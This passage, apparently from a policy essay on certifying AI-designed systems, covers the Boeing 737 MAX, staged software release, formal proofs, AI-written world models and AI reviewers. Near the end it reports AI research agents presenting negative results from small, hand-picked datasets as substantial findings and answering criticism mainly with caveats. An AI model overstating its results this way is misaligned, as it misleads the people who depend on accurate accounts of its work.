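On this basis Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the rating determined how strict the later safety requirements were. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and made the control column shake to warn of a stall, so the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

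FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft models. Boeing's analysis described how pilots would respond to a simple fault, but the aircraft could also produce a complicated one. The grid controller's world model contained a similar mistake.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, shows that Boeing had reasons to doubt its assumptions. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but the committee's staff found no evidence that it told the FAA.

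In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. According to the NTSB, pilots tried the change in a simulator and Boeing kept the hazard rating. The House committee reports that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, and the officials responsible did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

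The FAA had delegated much of the review to authorised representatives, Boeing employees who could act on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and one raised concerns in 2016 about faulty readings and repeated activation. The concerns never reached the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt "undue pressure". According to the House committee, not all of these failures to report broke the FAA's rules.

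Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.

The first crash came 17 months after the MAX entered service and nearly three years after the question about the single sensor. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In the meantime it relied on a directive that reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. The Ethiopian crew appear to have followed part of that procedure by switching off the electric motor that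 moves the stabiliser, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. Flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the original certification had complied with the rules. Critics have also blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilot training. Either could have contributed, but a safe design should tolerate some mistakes in both.

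More time alone would probably not have exposed the fault. Finding it was limited mostly by labour, because someone had to run the simulator with the sensor fault and all the alerts, or compare the 2012 result with the assumptions in the safety analysis. An AI reviewer with Boeing's internal documents might have made that comparison in minutes. If it had been given only what Boeing sent to the FAA, it would have missed the same evidence as the agency.

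### When early approval is tolerable

The record suggests four conditions that make a mistaken approval more tolerable: few people are exposed at first, someone is required to report harm, the regulator can withdraw the product, and withdrawal stops the harm. Software released worldwide at once may meet none of them, though it has advantages that medicines and aircraft lack.

The way a product is made or distributed often limits how many people are exposed to it at first. Doctors prescribe a new drug one patient at a time, and aircraft take time to build. Airlines had fewer than 400 of Boeing's MAX aircraft when regulators grounded the model two years after certification. A software company, by contrast, can update millions of machines in minutes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew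 it after 78 minutes.

A developer can choose to release software gradually, but a small release may take longer to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a flaw harms r users per million each day, N million people use the software, and investigators need k visible cases before they recognise the pattern. If each injury takes L days to become visible and the developer takes W days to remove the software, the number of people harmed is

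k + rN(L + W)

Suppose a software flaw harms one user in a million each day and investigators need 50 cases. The developer can remove the software within an hour.

| Users | Harm visible at once | Harm visible after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | About 54 people harmed | About 12,050 |
| 1 million | About 50 | About 170 |

Releasing the software to fewer people prevents most of the harm if the harm is slow to appear, but hardly reduces the total if it is visible at once, because the cases then just take longer to accumulate. A gradual release is therefore most valuable for failures that more testing before release would not reveal any sooner.

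The calculation assumes that people report every injury. US drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them, and *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 carried at least one requirement for further study. But doctors report only some of the side effects they see, and missing reports can matter. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew to recover by switching off the stabiliser motor. The captain recorded several alerts in the maintenance log but not that the motor had been switched off, so the next crew lacked vital information.

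Software can record its own actions more completely than doctors record side effects. But it can only record what its designers thought to measure, and it may miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as to a patient who follows bad advice. The developer usually holds the logs and may not want to share them. If everyone receives the software on the same day, researchers also lose the comparison group they need to tell whether an injury is more common among users.

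A legal power to withdraw a product is of little use if the regulator uses it slowly. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. A developer can technically withdraw an AI model far more quickly if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Even a model it controls may be hard to withdraw if hospitals or power companies depend on it.

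The last condition is that harm stops when use stops. Grounding an aircraft prevents further crashes, and many side effects fade after a patient stops taking a drug. A vaccine dose cannot be taken back, which is one reason regulators ask for large trials in healthy people. Software can do either kind of harm. Switching off a faulty grid controller may prevent the next blackout, but switching off an agent that has leaked medical records does not make them private again. CrowdStrike released a fix within 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up to receive it, and staff had to repair them by hand over several days.

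Still, a developer can correct every copy of a program after release, which a drug company cannot do with doses people have already taken. This could make provisional approval safer for some software than for medicines, especially if faults show up quickly and the developer controls every copy.

The 737 MAX shows why fast delivery may not mean a fast correction. An alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because of a software error. According to the House committee, Boeing missed the error in a test in 2015, found it in August 2017 and decided to leave the correction until 2020. It told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the Lion Air crash. Some had hoped that a software update would correct MCAS in spring 2019, but engineers found further problems, and the FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November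 2020.

Restoring an earlier version is usually safer than releasing a new correction, because the earlier version has a record of use and the correction has none. A drug company has no equivalent option for a patient who has already taken the drug. The operator of the grid controller does, but must keep the old system working and retain staff who know how to run it for as long as the new one has only provisional approval.

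## Machine-checked proofs and AI-written world models: what can be verified quickly

A regulator can check a proof before release, without waiting for real-world evidence. Until recently this was slow because people had to read or write every step.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. The mathematician Thomas Hales submitted a proof, developed with his student Samuel Ferguson, to the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998. It had about 300 pages of text and relied on computer calculations with about three gigabytes of code and data. After years of work, the twelve referees reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

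Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite the proof in a formal language that a computer could check. He estimated that it would take about 20 years of work. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014. They used proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. A small core program called the kernel does the checking. The kernel of HOL Light, one of the assistants they used, has only a few hundred lines of code, so people can examine it closely, which they couldn't do with the whole proof.

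None of those eleven years went into waiting for events, so the check was almost purely labour-limited. Someone still had to read the theorem, but its formal version is short. For any arrangement of balls of radius 1 that do not overlap, there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1,

number of ball centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

A mathematician can compare this line and a few definitions with Kepler's claim in an afternoon. Once the kernel accepts the proof, nobody needs to read the rest to know that the theorem is true.

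### Formal proofs by AI

AI systems have since taken over much of this work. In September 2025 Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had taken three weeks, with human guidance, to formalise the strong prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Mathematicians had been working on the same project since January 2024.

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were also finding the proofs. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had solved ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, with no steps left unproved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports a stated computing cost of about $2,000 for all ten.

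In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model found the solution in about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. These are the company's own figures, and the proof may be much easier to formalise than Hales's. But even a proof a hundred times harder to formalise would take about ten weeks at that rate, compared with eleven years for Flyspeck.

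### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model wrote them during an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

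About 42% of the main results had a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), whose count of 719 leaves out three withdrawn manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share published without full verification at about half. The two figures don't quite match, perhaps because they count different things.

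OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean would not have accepted a step with the wrong sign, so formalising these arguments before publication should have exposed the mistake.

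Outside mathematicians have so far offered more corrections and predictions than completed reviews. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, and warned that acceptance would take time. International Business Times reports that an independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

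Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. This would matter to a regulator too, because the company chose which results to release, and the error rate among those is weak evidence of how often the model is wrong in its unselected output.

The backlog is partly due to how reviewing is organised. For First Proof, another test of AI mathematics, the organisers paid experts to grade AI-written solutions and brought the experts together at Harvard for two days. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American, and presumably much of that time is spent waiting for a busy referee. Mathematicians could therefore check the most important unformalised results fairly soon if someone paid them to, though probably not every unformalised result. AI reviewers may also help with informal proofs, but their verdicts don't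 carry the same assurance as a kernel's.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can establish that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle took about six hours to prove a formal version of a problem associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean checked the proof in about a minute. Mathematicians then pointed out that the formal version was easier than the question Erdős and his co-authors had asked in a 1996 paper, so the proof, though correct, left the harder question open.

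Reviewers also have to check for added axioms. If a developer assumes a difficult lemma as an axiom instead of proving it, the kernel will accept proofs that rely on it. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so this check takes seconds for a reviewer who knows which axioms to expect.

A proof checker also can't establish whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August used existing ideas without citing them properly. A regulator may not care about credit, but it does need to understand why a system is safe, particularly when someone proposes to change it. A formal proof can be too long and unstructured to provide that understanding.

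Further gaps appear when the theorem is about software running on a real computer. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems designed to keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong answers.

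| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified program to the network, the disk or users | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

The last row is good evidence for formal proof, because the researchers looked hard for protocol bugs over about eight months and found none. The 16 bugs they found elsewhere came from false assumptions about things outside the proofs. For example, one proof assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice, but the system used a network protocol that can. One verification tool could report success after the program searching for the proof had crashed.

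Most of these bugs could have been found quickly. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 automatically. Verified software can be very robust when engineers handle that boundary carefully. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

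### Levels of world model

The assumptions behind the grid controller's proof include the whole world model. The Kepler theorem can be stated in one line, but to understand the controller's theorem, someone has to read the model's several hundred thousand lines. Faster proof search doesn't shorten that reading.

How much a reviewer can trust a world model depends partly on how people made and checked it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank six approaches to creating one by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

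| Level | World model | What it might mean for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old operating records |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | A neural network that predicts voltages but that nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed | AI-generated theories of the grid, compared with engineers' own |
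| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly AI-generated, that human experts have audited in full | The AI-written code, after engineers have checked every part |
| 4 | A model formally verified to be consistent with the laws of physics | Equations for lines and transformers, derived from electromagnetism |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A guarantee that the controller never issues a command above a fixed size, whatever happens |

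Level 5 has no world model, like level 0, but it ranks highest because it covers properties that hold in every possible world, so an error in describing the world can't make them fail. Few useful properties of a power grid hold in every possible world.

A level 4 model must be what Dalrymple and colleagues call a sound abstraction, which means it may leave out detail but must allow for everything the underlying physics could produce. They warn that creating and verifying such models would take immense computation, and suggest building them in layers, much as physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Even with perfect equations, the grid operator would not know which settings an installer had chosen on someone's roof.

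An AI-written model could be at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit, so an audit can raise a model's level without any change to its code. Developers can also mix levels, using strict physics for the equipment and a looser model for people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They instead propose listing possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe under all of them.

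The same technique could have protected the grid from the inverter mistake. If the model had allowed each home solar inverter either to stay connected or to disconnect when the voltage dropped, the proof would have had to cover both cases. The controller would probably have needed more power in reserve, which costs money. If the model allowed too many such possibilities, there might be no affordable controller that passes. The technique would also have helped only if someone had suspected that the inverters' behaviour was uncertain.

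### How quickly assurance runs out

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ shows how accurate a world model has to be over a long period. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most one in 10,000 at each step, so ε = 0.0001. After 10,000 steps, the assurance from a perfect proof is

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

More generally, when ε is small, (1 − ε)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵋ, so the assurance depends on n multiplied by ε.

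| Steps | Time for the grid controller | Assurance if ε is one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 8 hours | 99% |
| 1,000 | About 3.5 days | 90% |
| 10,000 | About 5 weeks | 37% |
| 100,000 | About 11 months | Less than 0.01% |

To keep 99% assurance for a year, the controller would need an ε of about one in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing this from operating data would take about 31 million steps without a model error, or about 300 years on one grid. Three hundred grids could supply the data in a year, but only if their equipment and customers were alike in the ways that affect the model's accuracy.

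The formula also assumes that the chance of error stays below ε at every step. The inverter mistake violates this assumption because it is in the code from the start but has no effect until the voltage drops, when the model is almost certain to be wrong. An assessor therefore learns very little about it from ten thousand quiet steps, and may do better to estimate directly how likely the model is to contain a serious mistake. If that chance is 5%, and the first large disturbance would expose the mistake, no proof can provide more than about 95% assurance of surviving the disturbance.

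### Testing AI-written world models

The best direct evidence on whether AI systems write faithful world models comes from *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers asked five language models to turn short written descriptions into formal models stating who the players are, what each can do and observe, and how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

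In the main test, the researchers used nine simple games for which they had written reference models. They gave each language model the same prompt three times per game, which produced 135 world models. A mechanical audit first tested whether each world model's code ran and was internally consistent, for instance whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to one. A structural comparison then matched each world model to the reference, ignoring differences in names and order, and followed both for up to three moves.

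The structural score combines coverage, the share of the reference that the AI's version reproduces, with precision, the share of the AI's version that the reference justifies:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

A score of 1 is an exact match.

| Language model | Passed the mechanical audit (of 27) | Matched the reference exactly | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 9 | 0.47 |
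| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 | 6 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 1 | 0.17 |

Of the 135 world models, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 matched the reference. The average F1 was 0.366 and the median was 0.178. The language models more often added structure than left it out. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the instructions had explicitly ruled out, and its version grew to 101 states, so a planner using it would be solving a different game.

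Repeating the request did not reliably expose the problem. In 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game, all three attempts had the same structure, but all three matched the reference in only four combinations. A reviewer who treated consistent answers as a sign of accuracy would often have been wrong.

Djaffal and colleagues also tested open-ended situations, such as dividing scarce resources among people with different interests. Of the 135 world models, 104 passed the mechanical audit. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed every time, while the other three language models passed about 60% of the time. The errors also changed direction, and four of the five language models now tended to omit expected elements. An omission could be more dangerous in a safety proof, because the proof does not cover anything the world model leaves out.

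A third set of scenarios involved cultural norms, and 125 of 140 world models passed. Naming the country often changed a world model's structure. In one scenario, an assistant robot received an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the prompt set this in a crowded part of India, Llama's world model let the robot go from analysing evidence to acting in two steps. When the prompt mentioned Native Americans in the United States, the same complaint led to a chain of 16 states. Djaffal and colleagues do not call this bias, because independent annotators have not yet judged whether the changes were justified.

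People can reasonably formalise the same description in different ways, and the scoring penalises a model that is more detailed than the reference even if it is equally valid, so the low scores don't mean that four-fifths of the AI-written games were wrong. When the researchers tried their scoring on ten hand-written models, three scored only 0.68 to 0.78, largely because of such differences. A looser method, which compared general features instead of matching states, gave the five language models averages between 0.52 and 0.82 on the same games. Llama 3.3, the oldest of the five, may have had the most exact matches because it wrote simpler models.

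The researchers also switched off the language models' reasoning for the games, so the results probably understate what the models can do with it on. The scenarios were tiny compared with a power grid, and none involved a continuous physical system. Nobody tested whether the differences would have led a planner to make worse decisions.

An automated checklist, meant to test whether each world model contained the right elements, passed all 135 games, including the one with invented bids. Only comparison with a reference revealed the differences. This matters because a new grid has no reference. If engineers already had a model they trusted, they could give that to the verifier instead of an AI-written one.

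A regulator could ask several AI systems to write the model separately and send every disagreement to an engineer. This would probably have been useful in the open-ended situations, where the systems often produced quite different structures. It would not reveal a common-cause error.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal methods would not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His basic objection was that a proof applies to symbols, while people care about what happens in the world. For example, engineers used formal verification on software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. The verification ruled out certain design faults, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing. According to one analysis Dickson cited, software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

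He also thought that many threats were too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine could never make anything harmful, he argued, researchers would need to predict how any new virus would affect a human body over several years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was a major achievement. Even a perfect simulator would need to start from detailed measurements of a real body. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a cubic millimetre of human brain.

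Ammann replied that a safety proof needs a cautious model, which is easier to build than a precise one. An engineer who can show that a component always stays below 50 degrees doesn't need to predict its exact temperature. For a virus, she suggested checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and she accepted that such a check was beyond current capabilities. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's, proposed something simpler for synthesis machines. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else.

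Omohundro's proposal is more practical because it no longer requires a model of the human body. The proof covers only the machine, and the board has to judge whether the listed sequences are safe. Part of Dickson's point about biology still stands, but the proposal could prevent a great deal of harm.

Another reply is that guarantees can cover short periods. If there is a cautious backup controller, the verifier only has to show that over the next few steps the main controller won't put the system in a state the backup can't recover from. With ε at one in 10,000, a one-day guarantee for the grid would provide about 97% assurance. But renewing it every day for five weeks brings the combined assurance back to 37%, unless someone uses new data to correct the model between renewals. The backup also needs its own model of what it can recover from, which could contain the same inverter mistake.

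Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is partly reasonable, but it doesn't show that people could read such a model, or that anyone would have one before the dangerous system existed. A system could also do great damage with a plan that usually fails, while a safety case needs a model that is almost never wrong.

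The two sides partly agree on scope. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify everything that makes a conversation safe. She recommends it for areas with solid science and limited chaos, including electricity grids and supply chains. Dickson accepts that formal methods will make cars and drones safer. They disagree mainly about whether conservative models can cover enough dangerous cases without forbidding most useful actions. Demonstrations on real systems would help settle this, but few exist so far.

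Dickson expected AI to help more with finding proofs than with modelling the world. The mathematical results of 2026 support the prediction about proofs. The experiment by Djaffal and colleagues is consistent with the prediction about modelling, but it is too small and artificial to settle the question.

### Auditing the assumptions

ARIA's 2026 thesis accepts much of this criticism. In it, Ammann writes that people need to audit the specifications and assumptions carefully because trust now rests mainly on them. Even the theorems are certain only if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. The thesis also takes up another of Dickson's objections, that a customer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. According to the thesis, anyone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it describes this system and not some other.

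ARIA is funding tools to help people with the audit, for example by flagging hidden assumptions and unusual cases. For scientific models of subjects such as climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker standard for a safety certificate, because a consistent model can still be wrong about inverters.

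Automated proof search could make such an audit much faster. Suppose the grid model makes 2,000 assumptions. An AI system could remove each one in turn and look for a proof without it. At ten minutes per attempt, a thousand computers would finish in 20 minutes. Engineers should then look for real-world evidence for each assumption whose removal left the system unable to find a proof, and can give the others little attention. The assumption that inverters stay connected would probably need such evidence, which engineers could gather by testing a sample of installed inverters.

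This only works for assumptions that are in the model. If the model leaves out the data centres that switch to their own generators when the voltage dips, there is no line to remove. The omission will stay hidden until someone who knows the grid notices it or a disturbance reveals it.

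## Experiments with AI systems as reviewers and replicators

AI reviewers could read the grid controller's world model overnight, and one of them might notice that it leaves out the data centres. A proof checker cannot measure how well they have read it. The best evidence of how well AI reviewers read comes from experiments in which researchers already knew the flaws in a piece of work or asked experts to look for them.

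### Finding errors and repeating studies

In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and asked AI models to find them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found about 21% of the errors. Only about 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so an editor would have had to read about sixteen reported problems to reach one. Some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had noticed.

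Zong and Zhang (2026) cite this test in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* as evidence that automated checkers still miss many serious errors. But o3 is about eighteen months old, and newer models would probably do better.

AI agents have improved quickly at rerunning published analyses. In CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, an agent receives a paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. At first the best agent completed about a fifth of the hardest tasks. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was completing about 95%, after the test's creators had corrected some of the grading by hand.

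Rebuilding a study from its written description is harder. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents had to write the code for 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best scored 21%. On three of the papers, researchers with doctoral training scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1, though these scores are also old.

Reproducing a result from the original data does not show that the data were right. Zong and Zhang therefore propose labelling every check by its depth. The table applies six of their eight levels to the grid controller's world model.

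| Level of check | What it would mean for the grid | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim check | Compare one assumption with its source | Labour |
| Technical audit | Examine all the equations for protective equipment | Labour |
| Execution | Run the developer's simulator and see whether it gives the reported results | Labour |
| Reproduction | Rebuild the model from the same engineering records | Labour |
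| Independent replication | Build a model from new measurements of the grid | Labour and time |
| Downstream validation | Operate the controller and see whether the model's predictions hold | Time |

Most experiments with AI reviewers concern the first four levels, which would not reveal a mistake in the engineering records themselves.

### One-sided verification

An AI reviewer that reports many false errors wastes experts' time, while a more cautious one misses real errors. In October 2026, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, described a way to improve this trade-off. Their method, OSVerify, separates the search for possible errors from the decision about whether each one matters:

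1. An AI model divides a solution into two parts and, if they are long enough, divides each part again.
2. The model reads the whole solution and then concentrates on each part in turn. It proposes possible errors and explains why each might invalidate the solution.
3. A second stage, the validator, considers one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each proposed error.
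4. The share of those 16 judgements that call the error serious becomes its score. The solution receives the score of its worst error.
5. The method rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers set the threshold so that the method wrongly rejects no more than a chosen share of valid solutions, such as 5%.

Nie and colleagues call this one-sided verification because it puts a firm limit on one kind of mistake, rejecting valid work, and then catches as much invalid work as it can.

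The process has two stages because finding an error means searching a whole argument, while checking a proposed error means answering one narrow question. In a test on research-level mathematics, the same AI model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging individual proposed errors, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

For the main experiments, Nie and colleagues used three sets of mathematical problems: Putnam100, from a university competition; Hard2Verify, whose solutions mathematicians had annotated step by step; and FirstProof-Eval, from research. They chose fairly weak AI models so that the problems would be hard for the checker, and gave the models no reference solutions or formal proof tools. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b when allowed to wrongly reject at most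 5% of valid ones.

| Problems | One judgement of the whole solution | Vote of 16 judgements | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0 | 38 | 70 | 90 |
| Hard2Verify | 54 | 69 | 85 | 83 |
| FirstProof-Eval | 0 | 36 | 58 | 62 |

The zeros mean that a single judgement could not meet the 5% limit. OSVerify left experts an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator. Extra votes on whole solutions soon stopped helping, so the improvement did not come only from extra computation.

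Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 research-level proofs, of which 50 are valid. At the rates in the last row, voting would leave experts with about 609 invalid proofs to read, and OSVerify would leave about 399. With either method, experts would also receive about 47 of the 50 valid proofs.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues reported them at the threshold that worked best on the test problems. In practice, users would have to choose a threshold using other problems. The method's performance also depended heavily on the limit set for false rejections. When the researchers allowed none, the untrained version rejected none of the invalid Putnam solutions, while the trained one rejected 86%.

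Nie and colleagues then used stronger models to review eleven of OpenAI's mathematical preprints. OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after corrections, so a regulator who rejected any paper with a confirmed mistake would have rejected eleven that were essentially right. OSVerify also found a mistake that people and twelve rounds of ordinary AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-standing problem in number theory.

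The method suits scientific discovery, where it is important not to lose a rare valid proof. A regulator usually has the opposite priority, because approving a flawed safety case is worse than sending a sound one back. In the research-level test, 42% of the invalid solutions passed. A regulator could lower the threshold and accept more false rejections, but at any threshold the method would miss errors that the first stage never proposes. Missing proposals appear to be why OSVerify stopped at about 85% on Hard2Verify.

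### Checking claims against the literature

Mathematicians can usually agree whether a proof contains an error, but a reviewer of most scientific claims has to weigh many papers that may contradict one another. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out from the literature what a field accepts.

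Ai and colleagues collected 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. One claim was that a certain protein activates another, and one was that a particular planet orbits a particular star. The curators' decisions determined whether the correct answer was that the evidence supports the claim or refutes it. An AI system could also answer that it was uncertain. For three of the databases, they removed claims that a language model could answer from memory.

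Reading up to five abstracts was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to agree reliably with the experts. On 406 of the biology claims, it agreed 60% of the time when it read one abstract that the experts had used, and only 52% of the time when it read five abstracts from a simple search.

Ai and colleagues built an agent, ProClaim, that keeps a structured record of the facts it finds and the papers they come from. After each round of searching, a separate program checks whether the record is sufficient. If not, the agent searches again, for up to four rounds. ProClaim agreed with the experts on 80% of claims from one protein database and 52% of the nuclear-physics claims. Across all 718 claims, these figures imply that it agreed with the experts on a little over 70%, abstained on about one in eight and was wrong on about one in seven. The general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex did better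 than ProClaim on two of the five sets of claims and worse on three.

The simpler methods tended to label a claim false when they had failed to find support for it. An AI reviewer of the grid model could make the same mistake. If engineers have published little about how home solar inverters behave during a voltage drop, the reviewer might find no reports of disconnections and conclude that the inverters stay connected.

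The agents were also recovering a consensus that human experts had already formed from published experiments. That consensus made the claims checkable, and none exists for a new world model. The agents' performance shows that AI could help a regulator quickly find out what is already settled, but it is weak evidence about whether the agents can settle a new question.

### Research that the original authors rejected

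*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the questions had no published answers. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of AI credits and extra computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They presented negative results as substantial findings, though their experiments were too small to support such claims. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

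AI review worked better in this study than AI research did. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewers raised many of the faults the authors later found. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their findings. A regulator who asks a developer's AI system to find faults in a safety case should therefore also check what the developer changed in response.

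Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It covers only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. These reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Because the AI reviewers recommended no papers for acceptance, the study does not show whether they would recognise a good one.

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would probably have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. An AI reviewer might be as consistent as these committees and still be far too unreliable to certify a power grid.

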